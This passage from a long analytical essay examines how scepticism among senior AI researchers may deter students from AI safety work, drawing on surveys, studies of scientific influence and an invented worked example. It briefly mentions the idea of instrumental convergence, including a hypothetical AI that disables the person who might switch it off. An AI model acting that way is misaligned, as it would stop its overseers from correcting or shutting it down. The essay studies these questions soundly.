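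The field's advocates are not neutral either. Almost all alignment researchers found the arguments convincing before they joined the field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many also have salaries and friendships that depend on the problem being serious. They have usually spent longer on the arguments than the sceptics have, which counts in their favour, but spending a long time among people who agree with them can also make weak arguments seem convincing.

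A sceptic's opinion is most useful on questions he has been able to test. A professor who has trained neural networks for twenty years can probably tell when a student's experiment won't work or has already been done. But nobody has comparable experience of whether a machine cleverer than people would obey them. The supervisor who put the hypothetical Leila off safety research was qualified to judge particular projects, but before trusting his view of the whole field, she needed to know whether he had read any of its recent work.

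Doubts about a project should also usually change a student's plans more than doubts about the danger. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, and LeCun's confidence persuades her to halve it. At 5 per cent, it is still a larger problem than most others she could work on. But if Hendrycks convinces her that her interpretability project can't succeed, the project is worth almost nothing whichever figure is right, and she should find another.

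A student benefits from hearing an objection that is sound. Wentworth's Alice left her research problem after a few months and took up policy work, where she may have been much more useful. Even a student who leaves AI safety altogether because she has found a real flaw in the case for it has saved herself years of work, and she might save other people time if she wrote the flaw down.

A student choosing a doctoral topic this winter can also ask a sceptic what would change his mind, and by when. LeCun has been unusually willing to commit to a prediction. He expects the AI industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different approach from LLMs, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). The student will soon be able to check whether he was right.

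## How common is this scepticism, and do people overestimate it?

About seven in ten of the AI researchers who answer surveys want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But a large minority of researchers think the catastrophic risks are overstated, so a student who meets a senior sceptic is hearing a common view. It is harder to tell whether people overestimate the number of sceptics, because most surveys record only researchers' own views.

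### Support for safety research since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Each time, it asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". The last column of the table adds together the "more" and "much more" answers.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more safety research |
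|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | about 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

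Most of the increase came before ChatGPT. Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 conference authors in 2019 and found 68 per cent support. The share has hardly moved since, even though the question compares the ideal level with the present one and the field has grown a great deal. Either researchers' ambitions for safety research have grown with the field, or they don't keep track of its size.

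The survey waves are fairly comparable. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones. However, the first two waves covered only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, while the later ones covered six venues.

The low response rates are more worrying. Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. If only half of them would have chosen "more" or "much more", the true share would be about 52 per cent instead of 72. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and co-authors report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about the kinds of people who took part. But AI Impacts could compare groups only on facts it knew about everyone it invited, and those did not include their opinions.

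Support for safety research is also weak evidence that someone believes in the danger. The survey's definition of safety research included work on long-term existential risk, but also on making algorithms easier to interpret, formally verifying software, and designing policies to spread AI's benefits. LeCun and Ng, who both spoke up for more safety research in 2023, could have answered "more" without changing their views. A professor could give the same answer and still tell the hypothetical Leila that there is nothing useful for her to do.

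### How worried are they?

In AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. Zhang's group got 2 per cent with a similar question.

Another question concerns the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and reports that the 1,321 answers in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

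Other respondents got a narrower version of that question, which asked only about disasters caused by people failing to control AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer to this version in 2023 was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for each of the other three questions about extinction or something like it. Failing to control AI is one of several ways in which AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but the mismatch suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate and were influenced by the wording.

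Portfolio reports that the median on the general question had doubled to 10 per cent by December 2024. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. Researchers had also become less confident that there was plenty of time. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in 2024 they gave the same odds for 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098, so researchers could still plausibly raise the "too early" objection.

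Most of them worry about other harms before extinction. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, and 77 per cent that it would help manipulate public opinion on a large scale, compared with 46 per cent who were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. These priorities are closer to those of Gebru and Bender than to LeCun's confidence that engineers will sort everything out.

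In October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the technology publication Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. The poll is too small to show whether the attack changed many researchers' views.

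The number of sceptics depends on how one defines scepticism. Only about 8 per cent of the Cybernews respondents dismissed the danger entirely. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 28 per cent did not say they wanted more safety research, 49 per cent put the chance of extinction or something similar below 10 per cent, and 54 per cent were not greatly concerned about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Many people in these larger groups would not call themselves sceptics, since even a 5 per cent chance of human extinction is frightening by ordinary standards.

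### Which objections do researchers accept?

Field (2025) asked researchers directly about the objections in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. The survey included nine statements based on the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. The table gives the share who agreed with six of them and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

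| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
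| People can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often wastes time and slows progress | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 20 per cent of them must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, because a person can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want somebody to check. The last row may matter more to a student looking for a supervisor, because far more researchers doubt the size of the danger than think safety work is a waste of time. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, although they were the most likely to call the risks overstated.

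Field found two clusters of answers. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people control, thought the risks were overstated, and tended to want AGI sooner. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. The clearest example is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, because staying switched on and having more money and computing power usually help with any goal. Russell's coffee robot, for example, disables the person who might switch it off. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of the term or knew only the name, and among academics the figure was 70 per cent. Even so, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some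 had evidently met the idea without the name or worked it out for themselves.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Fifteen per cent of people who knew "scalable oversight" well (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that one can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling the risks overstated was only −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Field therefore overstates the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern by calling it strong. Lower concern could also cause unfamiliarity, since researchers who think the subject is silly have little reason to read about it.

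The paper contains some slips. The abstract gives 78 per cent for the share who think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while the text and results table give 77. The survey found that 37 per cent knew at least a little about instrumental convergence and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well, but the abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. The results table also shortens "be concerned about" catastrophic risks to "consider" them, which is easier to agree with, though the wording elsewhere suggests that respondents saw the stronger version.

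The number of people in each profession is less clear. Field reports 66.3 per cent academics, 16.3 per cent industry, 9.3 per cent safety researchers and 8.1 per cent others, out of 111 people. Those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they fit a total of 86 exactly, split into 57, 14, 8 and 7. That would mean eight safety researchers, but every average for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people.

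Field acknowledges that the sample was small, that the response rate was low, and that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If they were, the true share of sceptics is higher than 43 per cent. The survey shows that the objections are common among people who publish on machine learning, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a share of 43 per cent from one of 35 or 50.

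### Would an article change their minds?

Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, which the survey software assigned at random. One, by Russell, explained why alignment is hard. Another came from Bill Joy's old warning about several dangerous technologies, and a third from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about preventing malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

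After reading, people were on average slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects, although readers found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to change, and that people may become defensive when challenged.

That reads too much into a weak test. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If their answers varied as much as those in the whole sample, comparing final answers between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Few people change their answers that much after reading an article for five minutes. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but people who have just rated a statement may repeat their rating to be consistent. The result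 rules out dramatic changes of opinion, but such readings could still have a modest effect. Field did not check later whether any change lasted.

### Academics and lab staff on self-improving AI

Researchers can also disagree about how fast AI will progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which build still better ones, until the process no longer needs people.

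Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier labs. This may be because lab staff see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. They may also have joined the labs because they expected rapid progress, and their employers profit when other people expect it too. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

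The 25 participants were also not a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 who accepted, they found seven by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal recommendations and contacts at MATS. People who thought the subject ridiculous had little chance of being invited and little reason to accept. Someone can also doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and still take the risk seriously, because AI could become dangerous after decades of steady progress.

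AI Impacts warns that its 2024 survey probably included too few people from frontier companies, which publish less and less at academic conferences. If those people expect faster progress and worry more about it, the survey understates concern among AI researchers as a whole. This bias would not mislead a student looking for a doctoral supervisor, though, because most potential supervisors work at universities.

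### Do researchers misjudge one another?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. In the textbook example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students were on average less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the typical student was. Students saw others drinking cheerfully and kept their own doubts quiet, which made everyone else's mistake worse.

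Something similar could happen in a computer science department. Suppose most of the professors are somewhat worried about AI but say nothing because they don't want to look foolish. Each takes the others' silence for contempt for the topic and warns students that working on it would damage their careers. Students could then be deterred even though hardly any of the professors are hostile to the topic.

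Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", yet 69 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey wanted more safety research. Both can be true, because researchers could want safer AI while regarding the people on LessWrong as cranks. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, and most of the people Gates interviewed that year had not heard of AI alignment.

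To test for pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people what they believe and what share of their colleagues they think would agree. AI Impacts' safety question and Field's nine statements cover only people's own beliefs. The closest thing to a proper test is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Julian Michael and colleagues (2022) asked 480 people both kinds of question in May and June 2022.

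Some of the guesses were very inaccurate. Respondents predicted that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and underestimated how many valued ideas from linguistics and other sciences.

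AI researchers can therefore misjudge one another by 30 percentage points, but this is poor evidence that they overestimate scepticism about risk. The respondents overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scaling, and people who believe in scaling usually expect powerful AI sooner. If the mistake carried over to opinions about danger, researchers might overestimate their colleagues' worry instead. Of the respondents, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, so a student in 2022 who assumed that most NLP researchers would reject such a claim would have been right.

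AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked alignment researchers paired questions of this kind in 2024. These researchers had already joined the field, so their guesses about one another are weak evidence of what undergraduates think their professors believe.

A student who follows LeCun online could conclude that nobody sensible in AI is frightened, but the news can now also make researchers seem more worried than they are. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of frontier labs. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not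 representative, but a student who watches all 12 interviews could easily conclude that almost everyone in AI is frightened.

Some students plausibly overestimate their professors' scepticism, particularly where professors who are worried about AI keep quiet. The surveys do not show that this is common.

### Does scepticism rise with seniority?

A student is more likely to be swayed by a full professor than by someone two years into a doctorate, but the main surveys group them together. AI Impacts surveys people who have published conference papers, many of whom are students. The academics in Field's survey had a median of about five years' experience in machine learning, and Field compares beliefs by profession but not by experience. Portfolio's account of the 2024 results doesn't break them down by career stage or citations either. The interviews about self-improving AI included nine academics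 (three professors, one postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students), which is far too few to compare by seniority.

In Gates's interviews, people who accepted both arguments for concern tended to have a higher h-index. This is still the best hint, but it is weak because few of the interviewees were senior.

Professors as a group could become more sceptical without any of them changing their minds. If the professors who expect powerful AI soon are the most likely to leave for frontier labs, those who stay to supervise doctorates will be more doubtful on average. The difference between academics and lab staff in the interviews about self-improving AI fits this explanation, but it would also appear if working at a lab made people expect faster progress.

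For want of a better figure, suppose that 43 per cent of the professors who might supervise a student think the risks are overstated, as in Field's sample as a whole. If the student asked three of them at random, there would be about an 81 per cent chance that at least one thought so, and about an 8 per cent chance that all three did. But professors help to choose their colleagues and then spend years talking to them, so three from the same department are more likely to agree with one another, whichever side they are on, than three people drawn at random from Field's sample.

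## Does a senior figure's opinion change what young researchers work on?

A professor who thinks AI safety is a waste of time can affect a student's choice of work in four ways. She may treat his opinion as information about the subject. His scorn may lower the subject's status, so that she would be embarrassed to tell people she works on it. He may control something she needs, such as supervision or a job. Or she may want a career like his and copy what he does. Much of the evidence comes from other sciences, and only some of it carries over to AI safety.

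### What each kind of influence predicts

If students treat senior researchers' opinions as information, those opinions should matter most to students who know least about the subject, and a famous stranger could influence them as much as a professor in their own department. The effect should fade as students read more for themselves, and weaken when equally eminent people disagree, as LeCun and Hinton do.

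Senior researchers affect a subject's status mainly through what they say in public. A remark in a private meeting can inform a student but does little to the subject's reputation, whereas a joke about overpopulation on Mars can reach computer science departments around the world. A student who worries about status may avoid the topic even while believing that the risk is real.

Gatekeeping depends on power over a particular student, so her own supervisor should matter much more than a stranger. LeCun can't stop her from working on alignment unless she wants to do it at his company. Like status, gatekeeping can change what she works on without changing what she believes. Its effect should end once she finds another supervisor or her own funding.

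Students who copy a senior researcher are likely to be influenced more by his work than by his stated opinions. If LeCun praised safety research in every interview, his admirers would probably still build the kind of AI he builds. This influence is likely to be strongest for students who see the researcher often or see themselves in him.

People deterred for different reasons need different kinds of help. A good essay might have kept the hypothetical Leila, who deferred to her supervisor, in the field, but it would not have helped Ruth, who needed a professor willing to supervise her.

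### What happens when a star dies

Influence is hard to measure because eminent scientists and busy topics tend to go together. To address this, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years of life, they used a library's matching software to find other papers on the same narrow subject, by any author. This gave them 3,076 small subfields. They then compared the change in the number of papers in these subfields after the scientist's death with the change in subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists of about the same age who were still alive.

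After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the loss. Most of these people had done little or no work in the subfield before. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, among papers that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations, so some very capable people had apparently been staying away.

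Direct gatekeeping can't explain much of this. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a star. The table shows how the increase varied, with percentages calculated from their estimates. Its last four rows cover only the more highly cited stars.

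| Subfields | Change in papers by people who never worked with the star | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6% | Yes |
| Star cited more than the median star | +13% | Yes |
| Star cited less | +4% | No |
| Researchers formed a tight clique | +7% | No |
| Researchers more loosely connected | +14% | Yes |
| More of the star's collaborators on grant panels | −8% | No |
| Fewer collaborators on grant panels | +14% | Yes |

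The last two rows suggest that the star's collaborators could act as gatekeepers even when the star didn't. But the economists point out that these are correlations, and subfields with well-placed collaborators may differ in other ways too.

This is good evidence that one person's presence can change what other scientists study, but much weaker evidence about LeCun. The stars were leading figures in the subfields that outsiders avoided, while LeCun and Ng criticise AI safety from outside it. A closer parallel would be a famous alignment researcher whose presence puts off newcomers with different ideas. AI safety is a close-knit field, so that possibility deserves more attention than it gets.

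The newcomers were also mostly established scientists rather than students. They didn't publish more in total after a star's death, so the extra papers replaced work they would have done on something else. A death removes a person's opinions, prestige, power and example all at once, so it's hard to tell which of them had kept people away. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to sciences where research teams work differently.

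### Prizes and reputation

Prizes show the effect of status more clearly. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) used data on more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines to compare prizewinning topics with similar topics that had not won. In the first five to ten years after the prize, the winning topics gained 37 per cent more new entrants and 47 per cent more star scientists than the others. Jin and colleagues found that funding did not account for the growth, which makes it more likely that people followed the prestige. Growth was greater when the prize rewarded recent research or came with money for the winner.

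Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to take off, though, and comparing topics with similar histories can't fully rule this out. Outsiders also learn from a prize that experts think a line of work has succeeded. And even if praise attracts people, mockery may not repel them as much.

Hinton won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, and he used the attention to warn about AI. If prizes draw people to the work they reward, this one may have drawn them to building neural networks rather than to AI safety.

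### The supervisor down the corridor

A doctoral supervisor can influence a student in all four ways, so studies of supervisors should find the largest effects. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, examined more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. They sorted each pair's papers into topics by which papers other scientists cited together, then calculated the share of the mentee's topics that the mentor had never published on. A mentee who worked on two of her mentor's topics and two of her own would score one half.

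The most highly cited mentees often began with subjects that were sidelines for their mentors, then moved on to subjects of their own. Mentees whose work ended up moderately different from their mentors' had more long-term impact than those who stayed very close or went very far. This suggests a compromise for a student whose supervisor has no interest in AI safety. If the supervisor has a sideline in, say, how neural networks fail on unfamiliar images, the student could start there and move towards safety later.

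Xing and colleagues included only scientists who had published at least 20 papers, so the study can't show how many people gave up because they disliked the topics on offer. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* reports that, in the life sciences, trainees whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to continue in academia and train researchers of their own. On that evidence, working on something the supervisor doesn't study could be a risk to a student's career, even if the supervisor never criticises it. But the trainees who resembled their mentors may just have been better matched with them from the start.

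Supervisors also pass on their contacts. According to *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026), doctoral students of late-career advisers were more likely than students of early-career advisers to work with their adviser's senior collaborators within five years of graduating. The estimated ratio in mathematics and computing was 1.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.43. Students of mid-career advisers in those subjects had no clear advantage. Advisers can therefore be mild gatekeepers without being hostile, since a professor whose contacts all work on computer vision can't introduce a student to alignment researchers, even if he likes her idea.

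All these comparisons are confounded because students choose their supervisors. *Diversifying history* (Risi, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) found that the topics of 21,548 American history dissertations from 1980 to 2015 varied with the genders of student and adviser. Some advisers may have steered their students. But a student who already wanted to write about women's history would have looked for an adviser who worked on it, and the adviser would then appear to have influenced a choice the student had made before they met.

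The same study suggests that a neglected subject can become ordinary, which is some encouragement to people whose professors ignore theirs. Women wrote most of the early work on women's and gender history, and men gradually took up its ideas. The share of journal articles by men that mentioned women at all rose from a quarter in 1954 to 60 per cent in 2009. But the change took half a century, which is longer than many people in AI safety think they have.

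Supervisors may have less power over students' research in AI safety than in chemistry. A chemistry student needs a laboratory, whereas someone studying a released language model can do a good deal with rented computing power. A training programme that accepts her can also give her a mentor outside her university. But if she wants a doctorate, she still needs a professor to take her on.

### Does it help to meet someone who does the work?

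Experiments avoid the problem of students choosing their own influences. The economists Catherine Porter and Danila Serra (2020) arranged for successful women who had majored in economics to visit some introductory classes at their old university, and compared those classes with ones that had no visit. The visits raised the share of female students who went on to major in economics by about 8 percentage points, from a base of 9 per cent.

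The visitors had no power over the students, so gatekeeping can't explain the result. Either information or example could explain it, because the students learned what people do with an economics degree and met somebody they might want to become. The effect was remarkably large for such brief contact, but it came from one university and very few visitors, so it could easily be smaller elsewhere. A visitor from an AI safety organisation might inspire just as many people, but the training programmes, unlike economics departments, would have no room for most of them.

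For AI safety, the experiment suggests that meeting an ordinary person who has made a career in the field may matter more to a student than whether Turing Award winners approve of it. A second-year undergraduate can probably imagine becoming a 26-year-old engineer at METR more easily than becoming Yoshua Bengio.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections for 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, and for another 13 minutes from the audience. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After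 a Public Event*.

About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in an anonymous survey beforehand, 113 filled one in afterwards, and 89 could be matched across the two. The survey adapted AI Impacts' general question about extinction, adding the assumption that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents picked one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the average, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and six chose a lower one.

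The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it. This is what we would expect if people were responding to information in the talk. But there was no comparison group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to be more worried after an hour-long talk on why everyone might die. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed.

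The event is weak evidence about students. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, while 13 were retired, and the survey had no question about whether anyone intended to do anything about the risk. Everyone also heard the same speaker, so the results can't show the effect of eminence. In Field's experiment, which unlike the event assigned people at random, reading short texts barely changed their opinions.

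A 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, which the paper cites, gives a better picture of students. About 40 per cent agreed with a May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement. The Harvard audience was unusual in that 93 per cent agreed with it even before Soares spoke.

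Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement a year before the students were surveyed, yet only 40 per cent of the students agreed with it. This suggests that famous signatories alone don't determine what most students think. But the survey doesn't show how many students knew who had signed, or how many would have agreed if nobody famous had.

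Even a large change in students' beliefs might have little effect on what they work on. In Gates's interviews, researchers who accepted the main argument for worrying about alignment were no more likely to want to work on it than those who didn't, although the numbers were small. If that holds for students, a sceptic who only convinces them that the risk is lower may not deter many. He could deter more by making the work look foolish or refusing to supervise it.

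### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Senior figures can also support the field. Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and Hinton, then 75, announced at the start of May that he had left Google. Hinton said he used to think AI cleverer than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies comparing older and younger scientists have found little evidence that the older ones are slower to accept revolutionary ideas, despite the remark attributed to Planck that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die.

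Hinton and Bengio could have influenced students in different ways. Hinton was past the age of running a large research group, so he could offer information and respectability but few doctoral places. Bengio still had students in Montreal and turned his own research towards safety, so people near him also had a supervisor and an example to follow. A student in Ohio who admired both men would have got much the same from each, namely a reason to take the subject seriously and help in explaining her choice to her parents.

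It is hard to tell from application numbers how much senior figures' opinions mattered, because so much else changed at the same time. At MATS, the number of applicants for each place rose nearly eightfold between summer 2022 and summer 2025. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and an open letter, Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction all came within about six months of ChatGPT's release. The field also gained money, training places and publicity over those three years.

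More precise dates wouldn't fully solve this, because ChatGPT also helped to change the professors' minds, as Bengio himself has said. A student who tried ChatGPT in December and applied to a safety programme in June might have applied even if Hinton had stayed at Google and said nothing. Publications have the same problem, since ChatGPT gave safety researchers something new to study. They also appear months after the work begins.

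AI Impacts' surveys of conference authors suggest that the two men had limited influence, at least on people already in AI. The share who wanted more safety research was almost the same in autumn 2023 as in summer 2022, despite the release of ChatGPT, Hinton's departure and Bengio's change of view in between. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, so the change of sample could have masked a real rise. Researchers might also have become more willing to work on safety themselves without changing their answer to a question about society's priorities. Still, the surveys are some evidence against the idea that a famous scientist's opinion quickly changes views across the profession.

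### People who went ahead anyway

Personal accounts are anecdotes, which can show how discouragement feels but not how often it works.

The clearest accounts in AI safety concern colleagues more than supervisors. The former researcher at a large technology company described colleagues punishing people socially for raising alignment, and Scott Aaronson admitted he had worried about critics. Both were describing a loss of status. Aaronson had tenure, so hardly anyone could have stopped him. If a well-known professor worried about what other scientists would think, a student with no job or reputation could reasonably worry more.

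Paul Christiano, Aaronson's former student, entered alignment years before Aaronson did, and his research later helped draw Aaronson in. Aaronson's earlier lack of interest didn't keep Christiano out. But Christiano was determined and exceptionally able, and as far as Aaronson's own account shows, Aaronson never tried to stop him.

Hinton's own story concerns neural networks rather than AI safety. When he was a doctoral student at Edinburgh in the 1970s, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, kept urging him to work on something else. Hinton kept asking for another six months, and Longuet-Higgins went on supervising him. Ruth never got that extra time, and a student can ignore an opinion more easily than she can do without a supervisor.

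Hinton's story is well known because he turned out to be right. Students who took similar advice and gave up neural networks had no reason to tell anyone about it, and some of them may have had happier careers.

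## How could one estimate the fraction deterred?

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 able students hear a respected senior researcher dismiss AI safety, and 6 per cent of them (36 students) later apply for work or training in the field. Of the 400 who hear no such dismissal, 9 per cent (also 36 students) apply.

If the dismissals account for the whole gap, 9 per cent of the 600 students would have applied without them. That is 54 students instead of 36, so the sceptics deterred 18. The fraction deterred is then between 1.8 and 33 per cent, depending on the denominator. The table also shows the results if the sceptics caused only half of the gap.

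| Deterred students as a share of | Whole gap causal (18 deterred) | Half the gap causal (9 deterred) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cohort (1,000) | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Students who heard a sceptic (600) | 3% | 1.5% |
| Inclined students who did not apply (128) | 14% | 7% |
| Students who would have applied without the sceptics (90 or 81) | 20% | 11% |
| Would-be applicants who heard a sceptic (54 or 45) | 33% | 20% |

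The figure of 128 depends on the extra assumption that 200 of the 1,000 leaned towards AI safety and that all 72 applicants were among those 200.

The 3 per cent figure is the relevant one for a student who wants to know how likely a professor's remark is to change what she does. For estimating how many applications a training programme is losing, the 20 per cent figure is more useful. The same loss means that applications would rise by 25 per cent, from 72 to 90, if nobody were deterred. The share of inclined students who did not apply comes closest to explaining why people who could do this work do something else. But nobody knows how many students are inclined, so the share of would-be applicants who were deterred is easier to estimate.

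### What else could explain the gap?

Students choose their supervisors, and a student with no interest in AI safety won't mind working for a professor who thinks it is nonsense and says so. If this explains half of the gap in application rates, 7.5 per cent of the 600, or 45 students, would have applied without the sceptics. The sceptics then deterred nine students, or 11 per cent of the 81 who would have applied in total.

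The bias can also run the other way. Students who never mention AI safety rarely find out what their professors think of it, so those who hear a dismissal may have been more interested in the field than average. If they would otherwise have applied at a rate of 12 per cent, the sceptics deterred 36 of them, a third of all 108 students who would have applied. The observed rates are 6 and 9 per cent in all of these cases, so a researcher who knows only those rates can't tell whether the sceptics deterred nine students or 36.

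Some of the students who changed their minds may, like the hypothetical Kofi, have weighed the sceptic's argument and found it convincing. Those students were not deterred in the sense used here. If there were six of them among the 18, scepticism deterred the other 12.

Others may apply because a sceptic annoyed them. Suppose the sceptics put off 21 students and provoked three into applying. Comparing the two groups would still give 18, because the comparison measures only the net effect.

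### When every place is full

Now suppose that the field has only 50 places. Seventy-two students compete for them, and 81 or 90 would have competed without the sceptics. All 50 places fill in every case, so the sceptics have not reduced the number of entrants.

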